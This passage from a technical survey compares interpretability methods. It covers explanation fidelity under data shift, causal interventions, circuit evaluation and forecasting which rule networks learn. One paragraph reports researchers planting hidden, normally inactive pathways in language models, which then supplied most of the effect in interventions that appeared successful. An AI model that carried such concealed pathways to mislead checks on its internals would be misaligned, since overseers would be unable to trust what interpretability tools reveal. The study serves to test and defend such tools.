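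Lakkaraju and colleagues use shifts that change a few features by a limited amount. Finding the worst single shift for a whole dataset is hard, so they find the worst shift for each input separately. An explanation that passes this test would also pass the single-shift test. In the two-feature example, moving x₂ alone changes the model's output but not the explanation's, which exposes the error.

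They tested the method on records of defendants, school students and patients. In each case, they built explanations of a neural network using data from one place, such as one state's courts, and measured the explanations' fidelity there and in another place. MUSE, one of the methods they compared, builds rules from the training data without altering any inputs.

| Method | Defendants | Students | Patients |
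|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| Worst-case fitting, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| Worst-case fitting, several decision sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Explanations fitted for the worst case lost much less fidelity. On the defendant dataset, though, the single linear model lost almost none and still ended up with lower fidelity than LIME and SHAP, because it had described the network poorly from the start. The version with several decision sets is more impressive, since it had the highest fidelity in both places on all three datasets.

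In another test, Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a simple linear model, so they could compare its coefficients with those in the explanations. Even with shifted data, worst-case fitting came closer to the true coefficients (a distance of 2.7, against 4.3 for SHAP and 4.4 for LIME). This suggests that worst-case fitting can recover more of the model's rule, at least when the rule is simple. But it protects only against the shifts in Δ. If an explanation disagrees with the model on some inputs, it will still lose fidelity when a different kind of shift makes those inputs common.

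### Scoring rules on altered data

Verma and Gupta measured how well sets of 20 extracted rules predicted a model's output on three kinds of altered data. One kind was just random samples of the held-out data, which is barely a shift at all. For another, they drew each feature separately at its usual frequencies, which breaks the correlations between features. For the last, they drew every possible value of a feature with equal probability, so rare values became common. These are the results for four of their ten datasets, as percentages of cases predicted correctly:

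| Dataset | Random samples | Correlations broken | All values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 96.5 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Wi-Fi | 94.6 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| Statlog | 99.6 | 81.7 | 33.0 |
| Abalone | 90.1 | 57.7 | 10.9 |

The rules for Statlog were almost perfect on familiar data and wrong two-thirds of the time on the most heavily altered data. Verma and Gupta conclude that such rules partly describe correlations in the data rather than the model. However, some of the errors may come from gaps in the rules rather than false rules, because a case that no rule covers also counts as an error.

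They then extracted new rules from a mixture of real and altered data, without changing the model. When all values were equally likely, the score rose from 71.9 to 89.4 percent on a basketball dataset but fell from 33.0 to 19.3 percent on Statlog. The added data came from the same two procedures as the altered test data, so even the gains don't show that the new rules would work under an unanticipated shift.

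### Changes in explanations as a warning

Explanations may also help people notice that the data have shifted. The method in *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) computes Shapley values for held-out data and for new data, then trains a second model to tell the two sets of values apart. If the second model does no better than guessing, the opaque model is probably using its features as it did before.

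Suppose a model adds two features, x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. If the two features swap ranges, the distribution of the model's outputs stays the same, so monitoring the outputs would miss the shift. The Shapley values do change; for x₁, they lie between −0.5 and 0.5 before the swap and between 0.5 and 1.5 after it. Monitoring the inputs would also catch this shift, but it would raise false alarms when features the model ignores shift, even though their Shapley values stay at zero.

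Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They compared its explanations for that data with its explanations for 2018 data from California and elsewhere. The difference was smallest for California and largest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to it. A developer can use this to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the model has become less accurate. The method can't detect a concept shift either, because it doesn't use the right answers. If hospitals stopped giving asthmatic patients special care, a pneumonia model's inputs and explanations could stay the same while its predictions became dangerously wrong.

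### The objection about unrealistic inputs

LIME and SHAP run the model on inputs that may never occur. To save computation, SHAP often fills in an unknown feature with values from the whole dataset, as if the features were independent. This can pair a child's height with an adult's weight. The training data don't constrain the model's output for such a person, just as familiar bracket strings don't constrain its output for `())(`. The resulting scores may therefore depend on behaviour that doesn't matter in practice. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that common words in their film reviews, such as "the" and "of", often had positive scores, apparently because masking them left ungrammatical sentences, which the model rated more negatively.

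Defenders can reply that unusual inputs are sometimes the only way to find out what a model does. If x₁ and x₂ always move together, no realistic input can show which one the model uses. Lakkaraju and colleagues think LIME and SHAP lost less fidelity than MUSE because they alter inputs, but the methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. An input that is unrealistic today may also become common after a shift.

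Another reply is to use only realistic combinations, by calculating the model's average output given the known features. But this changes what the scores mean. When x₁ and x₂ always match, either one is enough to predict the output, so the Shapley formula splits the credit equally between them even if the model uses only x₂. These scores help identify which features carry information, but not which features the model would follow if x₁ and x₂ differed. For that purpose, limited changes to a few features, as in worst-case fitting, seem a better compromise.

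*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explaining a model after training can succeed but isn't guaranteed to, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions, not a structure people can explain. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites a proof that methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how some neural networks behave. Oh still defends approximate explanations in science, where researchers can treat them as hypotheses about nature and test them by experiment. This defence works for a biologist who uses a model to learn about a disease, but it is less help to someone who needs to know how the model itself will handle unfamiliar inputs, because an experiment on the disease wouldn't show that.

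## The view that the mechanism inside the network should be found

Worst-case fitting alters a model's inputs to expose explanations that rely on the wrong features. Some researchers instead look inside the network for the mechanism that causes its output.

Supporters of this view argue that a mechanism found inside a network should carry over to new inputs, whereas checking outputs supports a description only for inputs like those checked. A network's parameters stay fixed after training, so the steps a researcher finds in it are still there when it receives an unfamiliar input. If a network keeps a running count of unmatched opening brackets and rejects any string that takes the count below zero, we can predict that it will reject `())(` without giving it such a string.

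A network can contain more than one mechanism, which is the weak point in this argument. Finding the one that keeps the running count doesn't rule out another that familiar strings never trigger and that overrides the count on other inputs, such as very long strings.

Researchers must also show that the internal activity they have found helps cause the output. Some activity may track the bracket count without affecting the output. It might still help to predict the output, as Li and colleagues argue, but it isn't part of the mechanism. To test whether the activity has an effect, researchers change it and see whether the output changes as they expect.

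### Swapping values between inputs

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a theory for such tests, meant to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings. A network is already a causal model, since each unit's value depends on earlier units, but it has too many variables for anyone to follow. A researcher therefore proposes a smaller causal model with a few variables, looks for the place in the network that holds each one, and swaps their values between inputs. If the smaller model is right, it should predict the network's output after each swap.

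*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a language model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The simple model has two true-or-false variables: whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" if both are true.

Suppose the bounds are $5 and $10. The last row below shows the first prompt after a researcher replaces its lower-bound variable with the value from the second prompt.

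| Prompt | Above lower bound | Below upper bound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item costs $3 | false | true | no |
| Item costs $12 | true | false | no |
| Item costs $3, with swapped variable | true | true | yes |

The network answers "no" to both original prompts, so a "yes" after the swap can't come from copying either answer. Testing outputs alone could never provide this evidence, because a network could give the same answer on every prompt without using the two checks. It could measure how far the price is from the midpoint of the range and answer "yes" if that distance is less than half the range's width, a procedure that has no lower-bound variable to swap.

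A variable rarely sits in a single unit. Researchers usually look for a direction in the network's activity, which means a weighted combination of many units. If h is the list of unit values at one place in the network and v is a direction of length 1, the swap is

h(new) = h(base) + [v · h(source) − v · h(base)] v.

This swap changes the base input's activity along v to match the source input's and leaves everything else unchanged. A method called distributed alignment search trains v, without changing the network's parameters, until the network's outputs after many swaps match those of the simple model. Some variables need several directions.

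Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1(network's output after swap i = simple model's output after swap i).

Like fidelity, it applies only to the cases tested, but it compares outputs after internal changes rather than on ordinary inputs. A score of 100 percent means that the simple model correctly predicted the result of every swap the researcher tried, though the model could still be wrong about other swaps.

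The score also means little unless the researcher limits how complicated the link between variables and network activity can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a researcher who allows any link can match any network to any algorithm. Most researchers allow only directions like v, and so assume that networks store information as directions.

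### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Huang and colleagues asked whether a known mechanism can show when a model's answers will be wrong. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, on five tasks with two shifts each. This table gives the model's accuracy before and after each shift.

| Task | Familiar prompts | First shift | Second shift |
|---|---|---|---|
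| Judge whether a price is in a range | 96% | New currency sign: 91% | Typing errors: 80% |
| Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | 98% | Chinese names: 83% | Reworded prompt: 71% |
| Name a city's country | 90% | Another language: 86% | Different worked examples: 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | Renamed options: 60% | Distracting extra option: 55% |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | 97% | Longer passage: 96% | Reworded prompt: 92% |

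Their best method, the causal-variable check, takes the value of a variable from a new prompt and inserts it into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model reached its new answer by the known mechanism, the resulting answers to the familiar prompts should match the predictions of the simple causal model. The more of them match, the more likely the new answer is to be correct.

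Suppose the model answers "yes" to a prompt with prices in lira. If it used the two comparisons, both variables must be true. Copying the lower-bound variable from the lira prompt into a dollar prompt whose item is too cheap should then change the dollar prompt's answer from "no" to "yes". If the answer stays "no", the model probably didn't make the comparison properly on the lira prompt, and its "yes" there is suspect.

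Huang and colleagues compared this check with confidence scores, which use the probabilities the model gives to its own words, and with classifiers trained to recognise correct answers from internal activity. As in the breast cancer study, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The causal-variable check scored highest on 8 of the 10 shifts and raised the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods.

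When the currency changed, the check's score fell from 0.907 to 0.856, a much smaller drop than that of the best confidence score, which fell from 0.793 to 0.631. A classifier that read the last position in the prompt fell from 0.955 to 0.627, so the pattern it relied on predicted well on familiar prompts but poorly on the changed ones. A classifier that read the causal variables also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693, so identifying those variables was not enough to keep its predictions reliable.

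The check's lead on this shift depended on how Huang and colleagues compared the answers. The version that scored 0.856 uses hand-written rules to find the "yes" or "no" in the model's reply. A version that compares the opening words scored 0.624, slightly below the confidence score. But restricting the confidence score to the "yes" or "no" didn't improve it (0.544), so the hand-written rules alone don't explain the check's success.

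The strongest result comes from the city task, where Huang and colleagues changed the country in the worked examples. The model's accuracy fell from 90 to 89 percent with examples from Vietnam, and to 72 percent with examples from Suriname. Between the Vietnam and Suriname cases, a standard confidence score dropped from 0.903 to 0.693, while the check stayed at about 0.93. Supporters of the view would expect this pattern if the mechanism carries over.

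But the check predicts only whether an answer is correct, after the model has given it. An evaluator can't use it to predict what the model will say, so it is not forward simulation. It also requires a lot of prior knowledge. Huang and colleagues took each simple causal model from earlier research, and only the price and name tasks had clearly known mechanisms. They used 10,000 pairs of prompts to locate the variables, and each check requires several extra runs of the model. They didn't try it on a version with 70 billion parameters because it would have taken too much computation.

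For the exam questions, the only known mechanism was the one for choosing among lettered options, which doesn't explain how the model solves problems in algebra or law. Huang and colleagues conclude that causal methods gave no advantage on these questions. The check scored 0.785 on familiar questions, compared with 0.810 for confidence scores, but it did slightly better than they did when the questions included a distracting option (0.810 against 0.770).

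Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but this pattern did not hold when the accuracy was close to 100 percent. Some variables in early layers had strong effects when swapped but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. A researcher can therefore identify part of the mechanism without finding the part that causes errors.

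Nobody outside Meta has full access to Llama's training data, so Huang and colleagues couldn't choose prompts they knew were unlike it. Instead, they changed details in prompts that shouldn't affect the answer and kept the changes that lowered accuracy. Some of these "shifted" prompts may have resembled the training data, and none tested a change in the task itself.

### A dispute over what swaps reveal

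A swap can change the output as expected even if the network does not normally use the direction that the researcher found. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally depends only on the third.

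Here a researcher tries to make the network treat an input of 1 as if it were 5:

| Case | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, swapping unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, swapping along units 1 and 2 together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps produce the expected output, but the second does so by giving unit 2 a value it never has on ordinary inputs. The direction combines a disconnected unit, which differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, with a dormant unit, which could affect the output but normally doesn't change. A researcher who saw only the outputs could easily conclude that the network stores x in units 1 and 2.

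Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops as John is handing something to someone. It must supply "Mary" as the next word. Earlier research had found that the model uses a signal about which name comes first, and that the feed-forward units in layer 8 contribute little to the task. Makelov and colleagues searched for this signal in those units and in the residual stream, the main channel to which each layer adds its results.

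The measure of a swap's effect was the percentage by which it reduced the model's log odds in favour of the correct name. A reduction of 100 percent removes the preference, and a larger reduction reverses it.

| What they swapped | Layer 8 units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

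In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. In the layer 8 units, most of the effect vanished without the disconnected part, and swapping everything made the correct answer slightly stronger. Makelov and colleagues call the layer 8 direction an interpretability illusion. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the test of removing the disconnected part to unit 3 of the small network, which everyone agrees is genuine. As a direction, unit 3 is (0, 0, 1), which splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, −0.4, 0.8). The second part can't affect the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If a researcher removes it and swaps along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction loses 80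 percent of its effect, so it would count as an illusion under this test.

This is a good objection to using that test alone. It doesn't apply to the comparison with swapping all the activity, because swapping all three units of the small network gives the correct output of 5. In GPT-2, that comparison still counts against the layer 8 direction. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the swap might disturb just one. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found similar directions even after replacing the layer's parameters with random numbers.

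Wu and colleagues also question whether layer 8 had anything to explain. Swapping the direction there changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent in the residual stream. They regard 4 percent as a failure to find the variable. The measure based on log odds can make a small effect look large, since lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as an effect of about 50 percent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so three parts could together reverse the answer.

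A second experiment, on factual recall, has a more serious flaw. Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made a larger version of GPT-2 complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues point out that Makelov's team trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so each direction may only insert one particular answer.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. The name matters less for predicting behaviour on new inputs than whether the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common swaps often push a network into states it doesn't normally reach. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

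Combining parts of two normal states can produce a state outside the network's normal range. Suppose a network's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the horizontal position from the state (1, 0) and the vertical position from the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell these two cases apart.

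In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then trained swaps on the altered models in a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, the pathways supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of successful swaps. Training selected the hidden pathways because it rewards any direction that gives the expected output.

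Liu and Chen also checked unaltered models by keeping each later unit within its normal range and measuring how much of a swap's effect disappeared. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful swaps relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one task on matching verbs to subjects, but only when they deliberately kept the search away from the genuine signal. The low figures are encouraging but not conclusive, because this check often misses pathways that combine normal unit values in an unusual way.

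### Using a mechanism to predict failures

A mechanism that explains a model's correct answers may not explain its errors. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a small set of components that they think performs a task. They test it by replacing the activity of all other components, for instance with averages, and checking whether the output stays the same.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for GPT-2's name task. The circuits matched the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. Errors are often near-ties that a small change can reverse, but the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with equally close correct answers. Ordinary fidelity scores can hide this problem when errors are rare. In one test the model made 225 errors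 on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still have a fidelity of 99 percent.

Many of the missing causes were in parts of the network that the circuit left out. Zhang and colleagues added 63 components to the circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Each component was an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) at a particular position. The share of the network's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

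Different examples of a task may rely on different mechanisms. Rai and Geva (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples from tasks with distinct mechanisms and found that standard methods can merge those mechanisms into one circuit. That circuit matched the model about as well as separate circuits did, so a close match doesn't show that a researcher has found a single mechanism.

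The best example of a failure predicted from a mechanism comes from Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives text in chunks of varying length, so it must keep track of the number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that it adds up the lengths of the chunks since the last line break. Attention heads then compare this count with the length of earlier lines to estimate the remaining space, and the model starts a new line if the next word won't fit.

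Researchers used a sparse dictionary, which splits a network's activity into many separate features, to find the variables a model uses to decide when to start a new line. They then tested these variables by altering the network's activity. Replacing the internal count in one prompt with the average activity for a different count changed whether the model started a new line. Erasing the count greatly affected predictions only where a line break came next.

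Gurnee and colleagues then examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. These heads normally attend to the previous line break, which marks where the line began. In listings of changes to computer code, some of them attend to the marker "@@" instead, because the count may need to start there. If this was the mechanism, putting "@@" into ordinary prose should draw the heads away from the line break and disrupt the count. It did both, even though the line was not any longer than before. The marker also caused errors when the model was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

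They tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same prompt to see whether any odd pair would have the same effect. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from computer code, and pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. This is strong evidence that the mechanism explains the failure. Someone testing only the outputs would have had little reason to try "@@" in prose.

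Gurnee and colleagues studied only one behaviour, line breaking, in one model. They recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well, because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer, and they say their approach takes a lot of researchers' time. They didn't measure how many of the model's other line-breaking errors the mechanism could predict.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harder test, a competition to predict whether a model that solved a mathematical olympiad problem will still solve it after changes such as new numbers, based on its internal activity. In the first trials, where guessing would be right half the time, a classifier trained on internal activity was right 58 percent of the time and one based on confidence signals 69 percent. The causal-variable check would require a known mechanism for solving the problems,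 and neither classifier uses one.

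## The view that an interpretation should be judged by its predictions

Gurnee and colleagues tested their account of how a model breaks lines by predicting that "@@" would disrupt the line breaking. Li and colleagues think that researchers should make far more predictions about unseen inputs, and that an interpretation can be good without identifying a cause. They think understanding a model means being able to predict its outputs under untested conditions. They compare such predictions to the tolerances engineers specify for an instrument so that users know when it may fail.

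Tests that change a network's internal activity may not show which rule it has learned. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine form for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One unit in the network triggers the masculine form, but it could be responding to doctors or to men. Switching the unit off removes the masculine form in either case, so this test can't show whether the model is biased about doctors. Having the model translate a sentence about a female doctor can, because the two interpretations predict different translations.

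### Realism and instrumentalism

Li and colleagues connect their view to an old dispute in the philosophy of science between realists, who hold that concepts such as quarks and gravity refer to real things that act on the world, and instrumentalists, who hold that the purpose of a theory is to predict what we can observe. An instrumentalist about the mind might predict that someone will take an umbrella because she believes it will rain, while denying that beliefs really exist. Li and colleagues treat claims about a network's internal structure in the same way. For them, it is enough that the claim "this network represents nesting" predicts the network's outputs.

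*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the search for mechanisms as a form of realism, because the search aims to find the one true algorithm. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. Several methods for interpreting networks likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. One reason is that several pathways in a network can each be enough to produce the same behaviour, so researchers can find many incompatible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends judging explanations by their usefulness, which includes helping people control a model as well as predict it.

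Realists reply that a theory's successful predictions would be a miracle if the things it describes did not exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts this argument to neural networks. By this argument, an explanation that keeps predicting a network's behaviour probably describes something real inside it.

But a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues point out that genetic studies link red hair to tolerance of painkillers. A doctor could use hair colour to predict a patient's response, although dyeing the hair would not change that response. They add that interventions can mislead too. Editing a single gene can activate a gene that suppresses tumours, so researchers may unintentionally select cells in which that defence is faulty.

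### The rules that 270 networks learned

To test their view, Li and colleagues needed many networks that behaved alike on familiar inputs and differently on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject bracket strings of up to 40 characters. Half of the training strings satisfied both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, and the other half satisfied neither. The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied the starting parameters, the order of the training data and the strength of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps parameters small.

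Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings of the kind seen in training. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like `())(`, which the equal-count rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

| Response to unfamiliar strings | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all of them | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| Judged by the first symbol | 18 | 0 | 0 |
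| Rejected at least 90 percent | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Other | 11 | 75 | 72 |

When Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their judgements of individual strings, they found a cluster for each rule and an unexpected third cluster. The 18 networks in the third cluster accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They rejected about 55 percent of the unfamiliar strings because about that share began with a closing bracket. They would seem to be guessing if judged by that figure alone, but their answers to individual strings showed that they followed a consistent rule.

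These networks cannot have used the same rule on familiar strings, because their accuracy would then have been about 75 percent. The rule gives the right answer for every string they should accept but for only half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage before settling on the equal-count rule. If Li and colleagues are right, the leftover rule is an example of the hidden second mechanism that would be a problem for the mechanism view.

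Of the 270 networks, 158 are in the last row of the table. Some of these came close to one of the rules, but others gave a mixture of answers. The idea that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between, therefore looks too strong, although Li and colleagues take the clusters as support for it. Only three networks rejected every unfamiliar string.

It is also hard to predict which rule is simplest for a network to learn. Weight decay made the equal-count rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but made the nesting rule more common in networks with two. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. Each LSTM rejected more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar strings, so none had learned the equal-count rule.

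### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its internal activity on familiar strings. They examined how much attention each head gave to every bracket at the end of the string, where the network makes its decision. They looked for heads that distinguished violations, their term for positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, from other positions.

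Here is an example with made-up attention values. The string has four openings and two closings, so both rules reject it.

| | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Closings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If a(j) is the attention to position j, a head tracks violations on a string when there is some threshold t > 0 for which

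a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j).

In the example, t could be 0.5. A head also counts if it gives at least t to exactly the positions that are not violations. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

Most hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to positions that aren't violations. On the string above, a sign-matching head would therefore attend to every bracket except the third. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81 percent had only the sign-matching type, 9 percent had only the violation-detecting type and 8 percent had both.

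No one-layer network had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 percent of those with at least one such head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings, but only 68 percent of the networks that rejected more than half had one. The 96 percent is also less impressive because two-layer networks usually leaned towards nesting anyway.

In a stricter test, Li and colleagues compared forecasts based on the heads with those a developer could make from the training settings alone. The scores in the table below measure how well each forecast separated the networks in the nesting cluster from the rest, and 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing. They held out networks at random in one version of the test, and every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay in the other.

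| Basis of the forecast | Random networks held out | Whole setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who has already tested similar networks on unfamiliar strings can therefore predict the rule better without examining internal activity. Internal activity becomes useful when the training settings are new, although predictions based on it are also less accurate in that case. A correlation found across one set of networks can be weaker in others, just as a shortcut can fail on new inputs.

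The five attention statistics are simple quantities, such as the largest attention value and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of them refers to nesting, yet they forecast slightly better than the hierarchical heads. This is a difficulty for the view that an interpretation should be judged only by its predictions. Someone who knows that a head tracks violations can work out what the network will do with `())(`, whereas the statistics don't explain why it would reject that string.

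Lee and colleagues also want interpretations to make predictions, but they require interpretations to be reproducible and open to disproof as well. They rate four common families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. They judge that attention meets none of the three, but their rating of it on prediction seems too harsh given the results for bracket strings.

### Removing the attention patterns

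A natural explanation for these forecasts is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head in a network attend equally to all earlier positions. This removes any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

A network could still follow the nesting rule after this ablation. A position that attends equally to everything before it receives the average of the brackets so far, which shows whether closings outnumber openings at that point. A second layer can then check whether this happened anywhere in the string. But if the hierarchical heads are essential to the rule, removing their patterns should make the network accept more badly nested strings.

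That happened in networks with violation-detecting heads. In networks with sign-matching heads, the ablation made the networks reject more badly nested strings, so they followed the nesting rule better. Li and colleagues found the same contrast, with smaller effects, when they changed one head at a time, and again when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. Sign-matching heads therefore appear to interfere with the rule they help forecast. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

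The improvement appears only when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecasts above, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. The classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attend to violations on unfamiliar ones. Sign-matching heads are associated with the nesting rule under either classification, so the finding that a predictive pattern can work against a rule still stands. But someone with only familiar strings could not have identified the heads that work against the rule.

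The ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6 percentage points on average, but its effects on unfamiliar strings were often large. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. The correlation may be weak partly because accuracy on familiar strings changed so little, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

Li and colleagues think the networks may contain backup components that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

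### Questions in English

The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, from July 2025, covered a single artificial task. The revised version adds 79 larger Transformers that turn English statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two are the same word in every training sentence.

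The rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that placed more than 20 percent of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 of the 79 networks.

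Of the networks with such a head, 76 percent mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85 percent of the networks that mostly followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with the head mostly followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head therefore helps predict whether a network will follow the rule, but much less reliably than the hierarchical heads did for brackets.

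It is also less clear why the forecast works. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would pass the same test. Familiar data therefore can't confirm the interpretation that the head detects main auxiliaries.

Ablating these heads changed the networks' preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and the networks still made no mistakes on familiar sentences. In this task, the pattern had no measurable effect on the rule. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general law.

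### Whether causal features predict better

Huang and colleagues argue that only the features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behaviour, and their causal-variable check usually gave the best forecasts. Sign-matching heads seem to contradict this claim, because they help to forecast a rule without helping the model carry it out.

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies forecast different things. Li and colleagues make one forecast for each network, so any trace that is more common in networks with the nesting rule can help, even if it is only a side effect of learning the rule. Huang and colleagues forecast whether each answer from a single model is correct. A trace that is always present in that model can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They need something that changes when the model goes wrong on a particular prompt, and a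 step in the computation is a sensible place to look.

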